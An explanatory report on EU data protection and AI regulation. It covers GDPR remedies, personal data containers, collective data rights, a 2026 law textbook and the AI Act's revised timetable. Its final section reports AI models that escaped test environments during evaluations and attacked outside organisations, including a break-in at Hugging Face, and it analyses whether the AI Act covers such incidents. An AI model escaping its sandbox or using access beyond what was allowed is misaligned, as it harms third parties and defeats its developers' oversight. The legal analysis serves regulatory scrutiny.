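Edwards and Veale preferred duties that apply before a system harms anyone. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment for processing that is likely to create a high risk, including systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions. If the risk stays high despite the planned safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator, which can ban the processing. A regulator could ask the letting agency how its error rates differ between groups before any tenant applied. Edwards and Veale mainly feared that companies would treat the assessment as form-filling. They also knew that many regulators lacked the money and technical staff to examine these systems well.

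The GDPR also encourages voluntary certification. An outside body could certify the software, by checking its design or measuring its results, or certify the people and procedures around it. Standards could differ between sectors such as housing and advertising. But privacy seals had a poor record. For years, TRUSTe had vouched for companies in Safe Harbor, the EU-US data transfer scheme that the Court of Justice struck down in 2015.

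Two individual rights, erasure and portability, seemed useful in narrower cases. Erasure suits someone who, like Costeja González, wants data gone. It is much less useful for changing a model, because removing one tenant's record from 50,000 will hardly alter what the software has learned, and it was unclear whether people could erase inferences about themselves. Portability lets people move a copy of data they have provided to another company. It applies only to automated processing that relies on consent or a contract, and regulators' guidance excluded inferences. In theory, people could choose the company whose profiling they liked best, but the authors doubted that many would, given how few bother to change energy supplier. They also thought that both rights relied too much on individuals to deal with harms that often fall on groups.

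### Personal data containers and distributed machine learning

People could also use portability to move their data into a personal data container, a device or service that keeps the data under their control and lets others run approved computations on it. Edwards and Veale mention Databox, a British university research project that designed such a container as a small computer for the home.

Suppose an energy company wants to recommend a tariff. Normally it would collect a household's half-hourly meter readings, which also show when people are at home. With Databox, the readings are stored on the household's own machine. The company supplies an app and states what data the app needs and what it will send out. If the householder approves, Databox runs the app in isolation from other apps and gives it access only to the agreed data. The app compares tariffs on the household's machine and sends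 back a result, such as that one tariff would save £90 a year. Databox records what data the app uses and controls what it sends out, so the company never receives the readings.

Distributed machine learning uses the same approach to train a model on many people's data. The company might send a copy of its model to 10,000 homes. Each device adjusts its copy to fit the local readings and returns only the adjustments. The company averages the adjustments, updates the model and repeats the process until the model stops improving. Results can still leak information, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct personal data by querying a trained model, so designers add protections such as combining the adjustments before the company sees them or adding random noise.

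This improves on a privacy policy because the limits on what leaves the house hold even if nobody reads anything. But the householder still has to approve the app. In a 2020 article on personal information management systems, a category that includes Databox, Heleen Janssen, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh argued that such systems still leave individuals to make decisions about processing they may not understand, and do little about the imbalance of power between individuals and companies. The letting agency, for example, could refuse to consider anyone who will not run its app, and the app could send back only the word "reject". The applicant would then not get the flat, even though her data never left her home.

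Veale later raised a different problem, the power of companies that control people's devices. During the pandemic he helped design a contact tracing system in which phones checked for risky encounters locally, without sending a central database a list of whom people had met. Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. In the Guardian in 2020, Veale argued that it protected privacy well but also showed how much power the two companies had, because they could decide what governments' apps could do on a phone. A company that controls the devices may not need to collect the data to have this power. Databox's code was open for others to inspect and change, which reduces this risk, but a large platform that ran the container would still decide which computations are possible.

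### From data trusts to collective data rights

Edwards had also put some hope in data trusts, in which trustees manage data, or rights over data, on behalf of a group. In her 2025 interview with Solicitors Journal, she said she had originally wanted them to provide collective redress for harms that are tiny for each person but matter in total. For example, nobody will sue over three spam emails, but a trust might act for everyone who received them.

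She no longer thinks trusts in this legal sense are the way forward. They are hard to explain and to set up, and they raise the disputed question of whether data can be property. Policymakers also shifted the idea towards "data altruism", in which people donate data, often medical, to useful projects. The EU created a legal structure for this in its Data Governance Act, but Edwards had seen very little evidence of transformative projects or lasting intermediaries.

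She still considers collective data rights "vital". Her example in Solicitors Journal was the Uber drivers whom James Farrar organised through Worker Info Exchange. Uber was not open about how it set their pay, so they recorded their own trips with apps and used the data to bargain collectively. Worker Info Exchange also supported drivers who went to court in the Netherlands, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely upheld their claims to information about automated decisions at Uber and Ola. These drivers relied on the same individual rights of access that Edwards and Veale had found hard for ordinary people to use, but they had an organisation to find lawyers and interpret the answers.

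## How does the 2026 edition treat AI regulation?

Hart probably published the 2026 edition in September, as booksellers had announced. Edinburgh Law School's *Book Launch*, a notice of a 10 December event with all three editors, directs readers to the publisher for copies.

The printed book may differ from the advance contents list. That list has fifteen chapters, including the introduction and conclusion, but Edinburgh Law School counts fourteen. Reuben Binns, who was due to write a technical primer, works at Oxford, which the law school doesn't mention when it names the contributors' universities. Hart may have dropped the primer, or the law school's list may be incomplete. The law school also includes chatbots and cyber security among the book's topics, but no chapter title in the advance list mentions either.

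### What the chapters cover

Four chapter titles in the advance table of contents of Edwards, Goanta and Urquhart's book mention AI. Binns's "Primer on Technology and AI for Lawyers" comes straight after the introduction, so readers would learn about the technology before the law. Edwards and Urquhart wrote "AI Regulation", Urquhart alone wrote "AI, Policing and Surveillance", and Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex wrote the one on copyright. The publisher's description mentions predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Urquhart's policing chapter presumably covers this.

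Edwards and Chen continue the older privacy material, and Urquhart adds a chapter on "privacy by design", which means building safeguards into a product from the start. Five more chapters concern online businesses. Goanta covers platform regulation and how people make money from social media, Lorna Woods covers the UK's Online Safety Act, Catherine Barnard covers gig workers, and Alessia D'Amico covers competition law. Such businesses use AI to rank posts or assign jobs, but the chapter titles do not show how much the authors discuss it.

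The advance title of Veale's chapter was "Infrastructural Control beyond Profiling and Data", but his *Publications* page now lists the chapter as "Into the iPhone: Smartphone Infrastructures, Internet and Data Law". Both titles fit his earlier worry about companies that control people's phones.

Neither the text nor an abstract of "AI Regulation" seems to be public. Edwards's other writing and interviews show what she thinks of the AI Act, but the chapter has two authors and may not match her views.

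### AI and copyright

According to the abstract of the copyright chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, Guadamuz (2025) asks whether anyone can own what AI produces and whether companies may train AI on other people's work. On ownership, he compares China, the UK and the United States, and finds growing agreement that a work produced by software alone gets no copyright, while one with enough human creativity may. He likens generative AI to Photoshop, a tool that an author uses. The UK doesn't fit neatly into this consensus because its 1988 copyright statute made special provision for computer-generated works with no human author.

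On infringement, Guadamuz separates input from output. A company copies books and pictures when it assembles a training dataset, and the model may later reproduce one of them for a user. Whether the input copying is lawful depends largely on exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. The British exception covers only non-commercial research. EU law also lets companies mine works commercially unless the owner has reserved the right, and American judges decide case by case whether a use is fair. As of December 2025, Guadamuz thought no jurisdiction had reached a definitive answer.

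Guadamuz suspects that cases about output will matter more in the end. They concern whether an AI company is liable when a user's prompt produces a copy, and whether it can then claim the legal protections that platforms have for their users' posts. A month before the date on his abstract, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced and rejected the argument that the users were responsible. He also covers the AI Act's copyright provisions, which require companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

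### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict rules for a list of high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and mark synthetic images, sound and text.

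Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document these models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable in July. It is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and, unlike the proposals to amend the GDPR, is already law. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the later dates for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe notes that the regulation left the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a short extension for companies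 whose generative AI systems were on the market before August 2026. The European Commission lists one new ban beside the eight older ones. It covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

| Rules | Examples | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Social scoring; most live face recognition by police in public | February 2025; December 2026 for the new ban |
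| General-purpose models | The large language models behind chatbots | August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Labelling | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generators |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit scoring, border control | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products | Lifts, toys | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

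Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so the scoring firm and the lender in the hypothetical loan case have until December 2027 to meet the main duties. Guadamuz's abstract is dated December 2025, a month after the Commission proposed this postponement, so a chapter finished then could have described it only as a proposal.

### What Edwards wanted changed

Edwards criticised the draft Act in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI policy. She welcomed the proposal in principle but thought it relied too much on product safety law. The maker of a dishwasher knows best how to make it safe and can check it before sale, but an AI system may pass through many companies and change with new data, and its risks depend on who uses it and for what.

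Edwards gave the example of an academic who publishes a training method for free. A start-up trains a model with it, a cloud company builds the model into a paid service, and a government department buys the service to deal with the public. The system may become high-risk only at the last step. By then the department may have no access to the training data and no legal right to alter the model, while the earlier companies can say they never intended a high-risk use. Edwards wanted providers and deployers of general-purpose AI to share responsibility. She also wanted deployers who use such AI for high-risk purposes to have access to the data behind it.

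Lawmakers did some of this. They adopted the word "deployer", which she had recommended in place of the confusing "user", and put duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Those companies must give technical documentation to anyone who builds on their models, but need not hand over the training data. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, attributes the new rules to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations. Edwards had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, as an example eight months before ChatGPT came out, so she anticipated the change but probably did not cause it. CERRE criticises the result because a threshold of computing power measures only one thing and departs from the Act's original aim of regulating uses regardless of the technology.

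Her second criticism was that the draft gave no rights to people affected by AI. They could not comment before a system went on sale or complain when it went wrong, although complaints from individuals and campaigners had driven much of GDPR enforcement. Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the national authority that supervises the market. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle anyone to a decision or compensation. The Act also omits Edwards's proposals for an EU ombudsman to group complaints and spot patterns, and for panels of citizens to comment on systems in advance.

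Article 86 goes further for individuals. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The decision must rest on the output of a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so a loan applicant could still ask for an explanation if a clerk at the lender had genuinely considered the application. The Court of Justice left that question open under the GDPR in Dun & Bradstreet. A rejected applicant still has to ask for the explanation, so the transparency fallacy is as much a problem as before.

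Edwards also called the draft's lists of banned and high-risk systems arbitrary. Member states had added insurance to the high-risk list with little explanation but had left out emotion recognition, software that supposedly reads feelings from faces or other bodily signs. She wanted criteria that a court could review. Lawmakers later banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and made it high-risk elsewhere. But they kept the lists, and they let the provider of a listed system avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. Edwards had warned that companies might game this sort of self-assessment and had suggested that a third party check it.

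Her last criticism concerned fundamental rights. The proposal mentioned them about 80 times but did not require a general assessment of how a system would affect them. *Article 27* of the final Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The lender in the loan case would have to do one, but a typical private employer that screens job applicants with AI would not. Nobody has to publish the assessment or consult the people affected. Edwards was hesitant about the cost of requiring an assessment for every system. The final rule costs less than that would, but it leaves out most of what she wanted.

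### The GDPR, innovation and Britain

By October 2025 Edwards was more concerned that people overestimated the Act. She told Solicitors Journal that it is "very limited" and does not regulate all of AI, since its mandatory rules leave out social media, algorithmic advertising and search. She is right about the Act's lists of uses, but its rules on general-purpose models reach further because companies build those models into products that aren't on those lists. Other EU laws cover some of what she said was missing. For example, the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their recommendation systems. This may be one reason the 2026 edition spreads digital regulation over so many chapters.

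Edwards thinks the GDPR is still fit for purpose and sees no need for a new legal structure. One problem with it is the transfer of personal data to the United States, where surveillance law makes it hard to promise the protection that EU law demands. The other is enforcement. Ireland supervises most of the big American technology companies in Europe, and she called its record timid. She thought Britain went easy on them too, because governments want investment.

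Edwards rejects the idea that regulation stifles innovation. She complains that British governments rarely define "innovation", which can mean support for small firms, open-source software or productivity. She argues that sensible rules help a market grow because people buy what they trust, and nobody would buy cars that regularly burst into flames. She also quoted a senior Google lawyer who did not care what the European rules were as long as they were the same everywhere. That remark supports uniform rules much better than strict ones, and Google can afford compliance costs that a start-up cannot. EU lawmakers have since delayed the high-risk rules, partly to ease the burden on businesses.

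Edwards has changed her mind, or at least become less sure, about whether Britain should align with the EU's AI Act. She was earlier frustrated that it did not, partly because British firms mostly use AI rather than build it. Donald Trump and American technology leaders then put pressure on the EU over regulation, which she calls the "Mar-a-Lago effect". Industry bodies were already trying to pause or weaken the Act. She thought Britain might now gain by presenting itself as a friendlier home for American platforms, though she attributed this to luck rather than strategy.

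Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later argued for the opposite course. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published that September after it had taken more than 70 written submissions, the committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. Much as Edwards had in 2022, it objected that large developers can pass liability on to deployers who are less able to prevent harm.

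### Models that escape their tests

No title in the advance contents refers to the safety of the most capable models. Woods's chapter, "Safety by Design", is about online platforms. Edwards and Urquhart may well discuss the rules on systemic risk, since an account of the Act would be incomplete without them. The first serious dispute about those rules began only in the summer of 2026, too late to be covered in a book due out in September.

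In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar admission from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission would confirm only that it was studying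 the replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reads this narrowly and does not think it exempts everything a company uses in-house. That seems right, since a laboratory testing a model it hopes to sell is not working solely for science. The companies have a stronger argument under Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release.

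Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and this test involved Hugging Face's real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and a test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation does not fit that definition well.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until retirement. That position is easier to defend for a model the company eventually releases than for one it never releases. The Commission's guidelines partly support it for unreleased models. As Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains, they count a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to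 Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act. This matters for Hugging Face because, by OpenAI's account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The exemption for pre-release testing would be much harder to invoke for any model that was already on sale.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, which depends on when something enters the market. Edwards had made the same criticism in 2022 and asked for attention to risks throughout a system's life. But her examples concerned what happens after a developer supplies a model to others, whereas the escaped models did their damage while their developers were still testing them.

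The remedies have the same weakness. The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which achieves little if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify what they could demand instead, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

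Regulators also depend on companies to report incidents. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the break-in, but according to Soares, it failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages.
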